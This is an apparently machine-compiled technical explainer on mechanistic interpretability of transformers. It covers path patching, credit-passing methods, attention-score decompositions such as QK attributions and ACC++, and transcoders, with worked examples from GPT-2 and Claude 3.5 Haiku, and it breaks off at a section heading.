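*Interpretability in the Wild* uses path patching to corrupt a single connection and measure how much the logit difference falls, rather than corrupting everything outside a claimed set of paths. To test whether head h feeds a later head r, the researchers patch h and freeze the other heads, as they did for routes to the logits, but record the query, key or value that r would compute. They then run the IOI prompt again, insert only that recorded vector into r, and let everything after r recompute.

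In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the name movers attend to "John" and copy it. To find what steers that attention, the researchers first examined the name movers' queries at the final position. They set aside the values, which seemed only to copy names, and the keys at "John", which comes too early in the sentence to reflect much about the task. Four heads had a significant effect through the queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four connections moved the name movers' attention from the correct name towards the first "Mary". The researchers called these heads S-inhibition heads because they steer attention away from S, the repeated subject.

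The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. To separate the two signals, the researchers took the heads' outputs from altered prompts and inserted them into the original run. New names in the same places keep the position signal but randomise the name signal. Swapping the first two names keeps the name signal but inverts the position signal. The resulting logit differences were:

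| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple formula fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. T is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted name signal:

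```
logit difference  ≈  2.31 · P  +  0.99 · T
```

Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal also seems to be relative, since lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference.

The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "Mary", not the first, so some earlier head must have brought information about the first "Mary" to that position. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values found four heads that do this. Two are duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0), which attend to the first "Mary". The other two are induction heads (5.5 and 6.9), which attend to "and", the word after the first "Mary".

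Inserting these four heads' outputs from prompts with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Using prompts with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. This is good evidence that the four heads supply the position signal rather than the name.

An induction head needs a label at "and" to know that "Mary" came before it. Patching into the induction heads' keys at that position found two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Patching into their queries found nothing significant. One complete path therefore looks like this:

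```
first "Mary"
   →  4.11, which writes at "and"
   →  key of 5.5, which writes at the second "Mary"
   →  value of 8.6, which writes at the final "to"
   →  query of 9.9, which copies "John"
   →  logits
```

If every head in one group feeds every head in the next, the three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, two induction heads and two previous-token heads form 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 paths. The two duplicate-token heads add another 3 × 4 × 2 = 24. Grouping heads by role reduces these 72 paths to two routes, one through the induction heads and one through the duplicate-token heads.

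The evidence is weaker for some parts of the chain than for others. The researchers didn't have time to check the weights of the duplicate-token heads to see whether they detect matches and copy positions. They also didn't work out how the induction heads, which normally help predict the next token, signal a position here.

### Longer chains and whole circuits

Each of these tests covers one connection at a time. On the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues extended the procedure to routes through several MLPs. They already knew that MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11. To find out what feeds MLP 10, they patched each earlier component along both routes together:

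```
component → MLP 10 → logits
component → MLP 10 → MLP 11 → logits
```

Working back in this way showed that MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLPs before it, MLP 9 relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8. These heads attend to the start year.

They then tested all the paths at once. They gave the circuit's paths the normal prompt and the rest of the model the prompt whose start year ended in 01. The probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the full model. When they swapped the two prompts, the difference fell to −36.6%. Testing the paths together accounts for interactions that separate tests of connections would miss.

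*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) describes a step-by-step test for a chain from A to B to C. It first tests the connection from B to C. It then records what A contributes to B while B's other inputs are held at their averages, inserts the result into B, and measures the effect on C. This isolates A's contribution, but B may respond differently when all its other inputs are average.

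"Path patching" can also refer to a looser test. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't freeze the other components, so its score for a pair of heads includes routes through any components between them. A high score shows that one head influences the output through the other, but not that the first feeds directly into the second.

### UNPACK: listing signed paths from one run

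Path patching tests paths that someone has already proposed. UNPACK, the credit-passing method from Chen and colleagues, proposes them. It takes a single forward pass and needs no matched prompt, gradients or training. Each component starts with a credit equal to its direct contribution to the target logit or logit difference. The method then passes the credit backwards in two steps:

1. Divide a component's credit among the things it added together. For a head, these are the positions it attended to. For an MLP, they are its neurons. Each gets credit in proportion to how far it pushed the output in the relevant direction, and gets negative credit if it pushed the other way.
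2. Divide each of those credits among the earlier components that produced it. For an MLP neuron, these are the components that wrote its input. For a head, the credit splits equally into a query, a key and a value branch, and each branch then divides its third among the components that wrote that input.

The steps repeat until the credit reaches the token embeddings. Suppose a head has a credit of 3 and one position supplied 80% of its output. That position gets 2.4, which is split equally among its three branches, so each gets 0.8. If a previous-token head supplied 75% of the key side of the attention score, it gets 0.6 through the key branch. The equal split isn't based on anything in the model, so it is safer to compare credits within a branch than between branches.

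Dividing credit in proportion to contributions can inflate it when large contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4 sum to 1, so a credit of 1 would be split into 5 and −4, and such errors would multiply at each step. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 80% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. Here it divides by 7.2 instead of 1, which gives credits of 0.69 and −0.56. These no longer sum to the original credit of 1.

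UNPACK drops any credit smaller than 0.001 when it lists paths. This also limits the length of the paths, because each head splits its credit three ways. A credit of 1 falls to about 0.0005 after seven heads, even if a single component receives all the credit in its branch each time.

The method can also start from any head instead of the logits, which lets it check the IOI chain one link at a time. Chen and colleagues ran it on 100 IOI prompts and ranked the attention heads that fed each group in the chain, leaving out layer 0:

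| Connection from *Interpretability in the Wild* | Cases in which the expected group appears | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads → name mover queries | 100% | 1 |
| Duplicate-token heads → S-inhibition values | 95% | 1 |
| Induction heads → S-inhibition values | 96% | 2 |
| Previous-token heads → induction keys | 98% | 3 |

The results also vary by branch, as expected. In the name movers' keys, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of only 10 and appeared in 48% of cases.

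On the greater-than task, the groups that Hanna and colleagues had named reached the top four once layer 0 was excluded from the ranking. However, each group took the rank of its best member. Of the six heads that feed MLP 8, for example, head 5.5 ranked second but head 8.8 ranked 31st out of 60 components.

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) use the weights to calculate what each path through values carries. They start with the direction for a logit difference, such as "she" minus "he", and multiply it back through the W_OV matrix of each head on the path. For an MLP, they use the gradient as a linear approximation. The result is the residual-stream direction that the path reads at its start. This works only with attention held fixed, so it can describe what a name mover copies but not the path from head 4.11 to head 9.9, which runs through a key and a query.

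### Contribution is not causal effect

The ranking above leaves out layer 0 for a reason. With it included, layer-0 heads fill most of the top places, and the induction heads fall from second to fifth among the inputs to the S-inhibition values. As the earlier comparison with three-name prompts showed, layer-0 components get high credit with or without the task. Across all three branches into the S-inhibition heads, the shares of credit were:

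| Earlier head | Share on IOI prompts | Share on three-name prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (duplicate-token) | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| 5.5 (induction) | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| 0.11 | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| 0.3 | 8.80% | 10.44% |

A component's contribution is what it supplied in one run, while its causal effect is how the output would change if it had supplied something else. If a head writes 5 towards the answer on each of two prompts, its contribution is 5, but replacing its output on one prompt with its output on the other has no effect. UNPACK measures contribution, so a high credit is a reason to test a path but doesn't show that the path is necessary. Chen and colleagues note that they couldn't run the same comparison on the greater-than task because they had no suitable prompt without the task.

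A component's measured causal effect also depends on which run is patched. In the two-layer example, f0 outputs 2 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. Replacing the 2 with 0 in the original run lowers the final output from 12 to 2, an effect of 10. Replacing the 0 with 2 in the counterfactual run raises the final output from 0 to 6, an effect of 6. The difference of 4 is an interaction, because f0's output has a larger effect when the input also reaches f1 directly.

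In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured this interaction for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts. Restoring the output of name mover 9.9 in the three-name run raised the logit difference by 2.575. Removing that output from the IOI run lowered the logit difference by 0.294, because the head's effect was much smaller when the rest of the model was also running on the IOI prompt.

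The heads at the start of the IOI chain show the opposite pattern. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads ranked in the top 26 when the researchers removed their outputs from the IOI run. When the researchers restored those outputs in the three-name run, only head 5.5 stayed in the top 26. A signal about a repeated name is useful only if later heads can act on it and the prompt contains the relevant names.

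The two rankings had a correlation of 0.509 in GPT-2 small and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When the counterfactual only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.919, but all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 in the ranking based on removing outputs from the IOI run. A counterfactual this similar to the IOI prompt raises the correlation partly because it no longer tests how the model detects the repetition.

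A claim that a path matters should include the counterfactual prompt and the direction of the patch. For example, the IOI chain describes what fails when information from three-name prompts is patched into a normal run.

### Skill paths

An ordinary prompt usually requires several skills at once, so its circuit contains paths for all of them. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the paths that belong to a single skill, such as induction.

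They begin by splitting up the MLPs, with a compensation term to make up for the nonlinearity:

```
mlp(attention + x)  =  mlp(attention)  +  mlp(x)  +  compensation
```

In the earlier example of a neuron with inputs of 3 and −2, the compensation term is −2. Adding it makes the sum exact by definition but doesn't explain the interaction between the inputs, and the skill paths leave the compensation terms out.

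The researchers split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 components: the unchanged input, 12 heads, the MLP acting on that input, the MLP acting on each head's output, two compensation terms and a bias term. They use ACDC to prune the resulting graph for the original text and for two altered versions, one that keeps the background but lacks the skill and one that keeps only what the last token alone would predict. A path's score is the share of samples in which it survives pruning on the original text but on neither altered version. They keep paths that score above a threshold, which worked best at 0.6 to 0.7.

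The test covered three skills: using the previous token, induction, and in-context learning (following the pattern of examples in the prompt). Each skill had 325 to 622 paths, and removing them cut agreement with the model's original output to between 0% and 8%, compared with 18% to 30% after removing 500 random paths. However, removing the in-context learning paths also destroyed performance on the previous-token samples, so the test shows that the paths are important but not that they are specific to one skill.

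Overlap between the skills may explain this. Of the edges in the induction paths, 74% also appeared in the previous-token paths, compared with 19% for ordinary ACDC circuits. This fits the idea that induction builds on previous-token information. The paths for the greater-than task shared 68% of their edges with the previous-token paths but only 13% with the induction paths.

Skill paths can't be checked by running them alone, because they are designed to exclude much of what the model needs to produce its output. The evidence for them comes from removal and overlap tests in one small model.

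### Too many paths to list

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, which limits each method differently. Treeify copies the input for every path, although caching repeated calculations keeps small tests practical. UNPACK has to drop small credits and keep only the highest-ranked paths, so it can miss a behaviour that depends on many weak ones. In the skill-path search, the number of model runs per round grows with the square of the number of layers times the square of the number of components per layer. For GPT-2 small, that is 12² × 29², or about 121,000 runs.

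Pruning helps less in larger models, because more heads survive it. Andersen and colleagues automated path patching with a rule that keeps a head if its effect exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations, with a stricter cutoff for early layers. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, one of their circuits had 221 heads, an average of about eight in each of 28 layers, and restored 73% of the logit difference. If each head could feed any head in a later layer, there would be 9^28, or about 5 × 10^26, paths through them, far more than in all of GPT-2 small.

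At that size, listing every path is impractical, but researchers can still test a claim about a group of paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a greedy search to find an initial hypothesis for how GPT-2 small completes "The organization estimates that [N]-". They ranked the model's heads by how much patching each one changed the output, then added them to the hypothesis in that order. With the MLPs intact, paths through heads 8.8 and 9.1 alone explained 72.8% of the effect, and paths through eight heads explained 98.0%. A high score means the chosen paths are sufficient on those prompts, even if other paths could do the same job. Researchers can then split the group by position or by query, key and value, as in the induction study, and examine individual paths only where the score changes.

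## Explaining why an attention head attends where it does

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Tracing the answer back through attention shows a strong link from the first "Sally" to the logit for "Sally". Some heads attended to the name and copied it, but the link doesn't show why they attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "sad".

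No method that freezes attention patterns can explain why a head attends where it does. Path patching goes further. For example, it showed that the S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend by changing the name movers' queries, but it didn't show which information in a query matched which information in a key. In *Progress on Attention*, a report on Anthropic's early experiments, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe why models attend where they do as their biggest remaining question.

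### Multiplying out an attention score

Before the softmax, the score from position d to position s is x_dᵀ W_QK x_s. If a researcher can write each residual stream vector as a sum of meaningful parts, the score splits into one term for every pair of parts:

```
x_d  =  Σ_m a_m p_m          x_s  =  Σ_n b_n r_n

score  =  Σ_m Σ_n  a_m · b_n · ( p_mᵀ W_QK r_n )
```

Here p_m and r_n are directions, and a_m and b_n measure how active they are on this prompt. The parts can be the outputs of earlier components, as in the four-term expansion for a two-layer model, or sparse features. With sparse features, the number in brackets depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it without running the model on any text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls it a pairwise attention potential.

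Some models, including GPT-2, also add a bias vector to every query and key. Each bias acts as one more part that is always active, so the full sum includes terms that pair a feature with a bias and one term that pairs the two biases.

Suppose two features are active at the second "Aunt" and two at "Sally". The activations are in brackets, and each cell multiplies two activations by the strength of their interaction:

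| At "Aunt" (query) | "Name" (1) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Expects a name" (2) | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| "Current token is Aunt" (1) | 1 × 1 × −1 = −1 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The score for "Sally" is 4. Suppose the prompt also contains "Tom", where only the "name" feature is active, and "the", where neither is. Their scores are 2 and 0, so the softmax weights are 0.87 for "Sally", 0.12 for "Tom" and 0.02 for "the".

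The largest interaction in the table, worth 3, affects the attention on "Sally" less than the interaction worth 2. Setting the larger one to zero lowers the attention only to 0.67, because it also raises the score of "Tom". Setting the smaller one to zero lowers the attention to 0.47. An interaction that raised every position's score equally would have no effect on attention. Explaining an attention weight therefore also requires the scores of the competing positions.

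### QK attributions and head loadings

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues applied this expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025). They obtained the parts from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active features plus an error. They then multiplied out the score for a chosen head and pair of positions and listed the terms, which they call QK attributions, by size.

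A large model has far too many heads to examine them all, so the researchers also calculate which heads carry each link between two features. For a source feature with activation a_s and direction v_s, and a target feature with activation a_t and direction v_t, the part of the link that passes through attention is:

```
Σ_h  a_s · a_t · ( v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s ) · A^h
```

A^h is head h's attention from the target's position to the source's. Each head's term is called its head loading. If three heads have loadings of 6, 3 and 0.1, only the first two heads' QK attributions are worth reading.

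This calculation needs features at every layer. Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs allowed links between features many layers apart, and each link could carry information through any chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any of the 12 heads or bypass them at each layer, so a link that crosses five attention layers has 13^5, or 371,293, possible routes. With features at every layer, each link crosses only one attention layer and has at most 12 routes through heads.

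The researchers also tried placing features on the outputs of attention layers and replacing attention layers with a learned substitute, but both left reconstruction errors that built up from layer to layer. Features on the residual stream avoid this buildup, but links between them also run through the original nonlinear MLPs, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt it was computed on.

### What the heads matched in Claude 3.5 Haiku

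For the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the link from "Sally" to the answer. Their QK attributions suggested two overlapping rules, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. To test the second rule, Kamath and colleagues took 3% to 10% of the model's heads, those with high loadings, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from these heads' keys only. The heads could still copy the name if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. (The test needed this many heads partly because later heads compensated for the altered ones.)

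An earlier step had to mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. The heads that carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" matched "first name" features in the query with "title preceding a name" features in the key. This is the previous-token step of an induction head, but it depends on the kind of word as well as its position. The researchers left open how position contributes, for example when a text mentions several people with titles.

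A head can match several pairs of query and key features at once. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", the "Mary" feature in the query matches the "token after Mary" feature in the key. The query's feature for names of aunts and uncles also matches the same feature in the key. The cross terms between the two pairs are weak, so no single pair of directions can describe the head's behaviour on this prompt.

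Antonyms involve a different kind of match. Given a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (large). The earlier attribution graph showed features for "small" feeding features for "large", but not what caused the reversal. A limited set of heads carried these links, and their queries contained "opposite" features. Suppressing those features made the model predict "petit" or synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but weaker effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar arrangement for "large" and "small" in a model trained to use fewer attention connections, where a few heads moved the information and their OV circuits turned the representation of "large" into that of "small".

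Answers to multiple-choice questions depend even more on where heads attend. When the model is asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B", and a frozen graph shows only that the letter came from option B. The QK attributions showed that the heads' queries matched "correct answer" features on that option's tokens. Some of this came from the query bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt, and more strongly when the model has to choose an option. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C could change the model's answer. The researchers couldn't fully explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

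In another case, the answer depended on which heads linked the features. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both prompts, broadly similar features at "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, but they do so through different heads. Those called concordance heads carry the link when the colour fits, and those called discordance heads carry it when the colour doesn't. A match between "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while "red" has the opposite effects.

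Adding a "red" feature to these heads' queries and suppressing a "yellow" one swapped which set of heads attended to "banana", and the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The researchers found no clear sign that the model worked out the right sum or colour and then compared it with the one given.

These interventions are good evidence that the matches matter on the prompts tested. But the method doesn't automatically identify which terms at competing positions explain why a head did not attend there, so a researcher has to read through them by hand.

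### ACC++: finding what causes one attention weight

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the competition from the start. Its method, ACC++, searches for the information that would have to disappear for a head to stop attending to a particular token. ACC++ refines attention-causal communication (ACC), which Franco and Crovella (2025) introduced in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. The earlier *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced parts of GPT-2's IOI circuit through features passed between heads.

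ACC++ doesn't need sparse autoencoders, because it takes its directions from the head's own weights. A singular value decomposition writes W_QK as a sum of simple matrices, each with a query direction u_k, a key direction v_k and a strength σ_k:

```
W_QK   =  Σ_k  σ_k · u_k v_kᵀ

score  =  Σ_k  (x_d · u_k) · σ_k · (v_k · x_s)
```

In GPT-2 small, each head has at most 64 such pairs. A query direction interacts only with its own key direction, so there are no cross terms like those in the two-by-two table. The price is that the directions come without labels, and nothing guarantees that each one has a single readable meaning. The method then works as follows:

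1. Choose a head that attends strongly from position d to position s.
2. Split the residual stream at d into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the query directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A layer-9 head in GPT-2 small has 117 earlier heads and MLPs plus the embedding, which gives 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates.
3. Score every candidate by its effect on the attention weight after the softmax.
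4. Remove the highest-scoring candidates one by one, recomputing the attention each time, until the weight falls below a threshold τ. The removed candidates are the explanation.
5. Do the same for the key side, then repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote the removed signals, and so on back through the model.

The trace starts from the components with a direct effect on the logits. A candidate component on the key side also affects the competing positions, so ACC++ removes the component's output along a key direction from every position the head could attend to.

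Step 3 uses integrated gradients, which the edge-pruning methods also use, but here the averaging runs over the softmax. All the scores grow together from zero to their full values, and each candidate i receives:

```
credit_i  =  ∫₀¹  w_s(t) · [ c_is  −  Σ_j w_j(t) · c_ij ]  dt
```

Here c_ij is what candidate i adds to the score of position j, and w(t) are the attention weights when every score is multiplied by t. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the score of s with the attention-weighted average of what it adds across all positions. A candidate that adds the same amount to every position's score therefore gets no credit.

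In the Aunt Sally example, each query feature counts as one candidate. "Expects a name" adds 3, 3 and 0 to the scores of "Sally", "Tom" and "the", while "current token is Aunt" adds 1, −1 and 0. "Expects a name" gets a credit of 0.19 and "current token is Aunt" gets 0.35, even though the first adds three times as much to the score of "Sally". Removing "current token is Aunt" lowers the attention on "Sally" from 0.87 to 0.49. If τ is 0.5, the search stops there. If the search instead ranked features by their contribution to the score, it would remove "expects a name" first, which would only lower the attention to 0.67, so it would have to remove the other feature too.

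ACC++ sets the threshold τ to k/d, where d is the number of positions the head can attend to and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. With k at 2.5, the value used for IOI, the threshold at the fifteenth token is 0.17. The choice of k is a heuristic, and lower values produce larger graphs.

### Bias terms and rotary positions

Many newer models also use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The score then depends on the distance between two tokens as well as their contents. For example, if a query and a key both equal (1, 0) before rotation and each position adds 30° of rotation, their dot product is 0.87 for neighbouring tokens and 0 for tokens three positions apart. In effect, the head has a different W_QK for every distance.

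The original ACC method used a separate matrix for each distance. ACC++ instead moves the rotations, and any biases, into the token vectors:

```
score  =  (x_d + c_d)ᵀ M_d · W_QK · M_s (x_s + c_s)
```

The vectors c_d and c_s reproduce the query and key biases, and the matrices M_d and M_s reproduce the rotations at positions d and s. The match is exact if the query and key weight matrices have full rank, which the researchers checked in their models. One decomposition of W_QK then works for every pair of positions. However, its directions describe the transformed vectors, so the same output from an earlier head can produce different signals at different positions.

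### Smaller graphs, and how readable they are

The average number of edges fell sharply compared with ACC:

| Task | Model | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |

Franco and colleagues attribute their smaller circuits to two changes from ACC. ACC chose components and directions separately, so it could include combinations that carried nothing important. It also replaced the softmax with a linear approximation, which brought in components that made no real difference to attention. The smaller circuits matched earlier reference circuits about as well as ACC's did.

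However, the small size is partly due to ACC++ stopping once it has removed enough to break the attention. It can therefore leave out other information that supported the attention, like "expects a name" in the example. The test also measures the effect on only one head, so it shows that the head would attend less to a token but doesn't establish that the model's answer would change. In separate tests, removing or amplifying the signals changed IOI performance more than doing the same to random signals.

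To test whether people could interpret the signals, the researchers collected passages where each one was strong and had a language model write a short description. A second model then judged whether the description fitted those passages and some random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong passages than for the random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. This is a weak test, since a description only has to do better than chance.

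The descriptions can still make a trace easier to follow. When Gemma-2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the trace shows MLP 17 writing a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas". The signal's automatic label is about geographic associations. Head 18.5 then brings "Austin" to the end of the prompt. ACC++ doesn't trace the inputs that cause an MLP's output, so it can't explain why MLP 17 wrote that signal.

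### IOI circuits that change with the wording

Because ACC++ traces one prompt at a time, Franco and colleagues could check whether IOI has a single circuit. They traced prompts from 15 templates in both name orders, then grouped the circuits by how many edges and directions they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to whether the indirect object or the subject came first, and the rest of the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more and smaller groups, which followed the wording of the templates.

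The two GPT-2 groups share many components, including name mover 9.9, but this head receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that is automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, this signal can't identify it, and the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure.

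This adds detail to the 2022 finding that the S-inhibition heads pass on a position signal as well as a name signal. The original study averaged over both name orders, which would hide a difference between them. A list of heads can therefore stay much the same across prompts while the information that determines where those heads attend changes.

A similar pattern appeared across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Its IOI circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese reused components but often relied on different signals. The circuits grouped first by template structure and then by language. The average difference between two languages' circuits correlated with how distantly related the languages are (0.88), though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

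### Testing a guess about what a head matches

Singular directions and sparse features have to be interpreted after they are found. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead start with a feature they have already named and look for the part of the QK circuit that matches it.

They collect queries and two sets of keys. In the positive set, the key matches the query on the chosen feature, such as belonging to the category the prompt asks about. In the negative set, it doesn't. Everything else should be the same on average. They then compute:

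```
ΔC  =  average of q kᵀ over positive pairs  −  average of q kᵀ over negative pairs
```

Suppose queries and keys have two entries. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the category, and the second records something else. The product of the first entries averages 1 over positive pairs and −1 over negative ones. The product of the second entries has the same average in both sets, so it cancels in the difference, ΔC. This leaves a matrix with a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the category occupies one direction. In general, a singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the number of directions the feature uses and the directions themselves in queries and keys.

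On small attention heads trained with known features, the method recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had room for all of them. When the head didn't have room, it packed two features into overlapping directions, and the method couldn't separate them properly.

In Llama 3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues applied this method to heads that pick out list items of a requested category, such as fruits. Each of five categories used a single direction. Swapping two tokens' keys within the space spanned by these five directions moved much of the attention from one token to the other, far more than swapping them within a random five-dimensional space. It didn't move all the attention, so these heads also match on something else.

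They also studied prompts that place objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds the jam. Earlier work had found that models retrieve the answer in more than one way, including by the order of the object-box pairs and by the object's identity. The order feature usually took up 2 or 3 directions and the identity feature 9 or 10. Swapping keys in either feature's subspace moved some of the attention, and swapping them in both moved most of it.

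The researchers projected the query onto each space in turn to split a head's scores into a part from order, a part from identity and an unexplained remainder. The split exposed small errors that the softmax would hide, such as a score for the wrong box based on its order. When the two spaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever space the researchers remove first.

Contrastive covariances need no trained features, and the remainder shows how much of the attention score the hypothesized features don't explain. But the method can only find features that someone has thought of, so ACC++ and QK attributions are better starting points when there is no hypothesis.

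### The same head on ordinary text

An explanation from one prompt may describe only a small part of what a head does. In May 2026, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic released HeadVis, a tool for viewing a head's attention across a large sample of text together with its QK attributions. They re-examined one of the heads from the multiple-choice example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of the passages that activated the head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped with sentiment classification and with dialogue between two speakers.

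In each case, the head's query contained a feature indicating that the model was about to produce some kind of content, and its key contained a feature marking that content as relevant. These relevance features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. "Answer selection" therefore seems to be one instance of a broader behaviour. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single function, but they couldn't state it precisely enough to test.

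Another head had several functions. Earlier work had described it as measuring line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. It also attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words. Attributions for a few examples can suggest a rule without showing its limits. QK attributions for individual years suggested a rule that covered all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

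Looking at attention alone can also suggest the wrong rule. One head attended between places and people, which looked like a preference for related pairs. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one city that didn't. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's weights explain why. Countries and their own cities have similar vectors in the residual stream (an average cosine similarity of 0.17), but after the query and key projections their similarity is −0.47, compared with about zero for countries and foreign cities. But this preference for unrelated pairs fitted only some of the head's behaviour on ordinary text.

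ACC++ signals most often use a single direction. Breaking one attention weight on one prompt may take only that many, while the same head uses many others elsewhere. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce whole attention patterns by summing single-direction matches, but couldn't do so accurately with a reasonable number of active features. The box-finding heads needed 9 or 10 directions just to identify objects.

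A single head may not be the right unit either. Jermyn and colleagues trained features to imitate an attention layer and found that tying each feature to one head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces, and the attention pieces typically spanned several heads. One query piece, active on certain forms of "to be", combined with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours in larger models are spread across heads in this way, but they know of no confirmed case.

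## Tracing finer parts than heads and MLPs

A single attention head can do several unrelated jobs, as the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku does. A graph with one node for that head doesn't show which job it is doing on a given prompt.

MLPs are even coarser units than heads. Each one in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Paths are also hard to trace through MLPs, because there is no obvious way to divide a neuron's nonlinear output among its inputs.

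Researchers have tried replacing each MLP with a more readable approximation, splitting the model's own weights into small pieces, and changing the model so that it uses fewer connections.

### Replacing MLPs with features

A transcoder is a wide network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its hidden units are called features. Only a few are active on any given token, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. Sparse autoencoders also produce features, but they reconstruct a vector at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder approximates the MLP's computation and so can replace the MLP in the graph.

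Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

```
activations at layer l           =  JumpReLU( W_enc^l · x^l )

predicted MLP output at layer l  =  Σ_{k ≤ l}  W_dec^{k→l} · (activations at layer k)
```

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

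When the researchers replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with transcoders, its most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from its own tasks, so the two figures don't show how much transcoders improved in between.

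### Edges and error nodes

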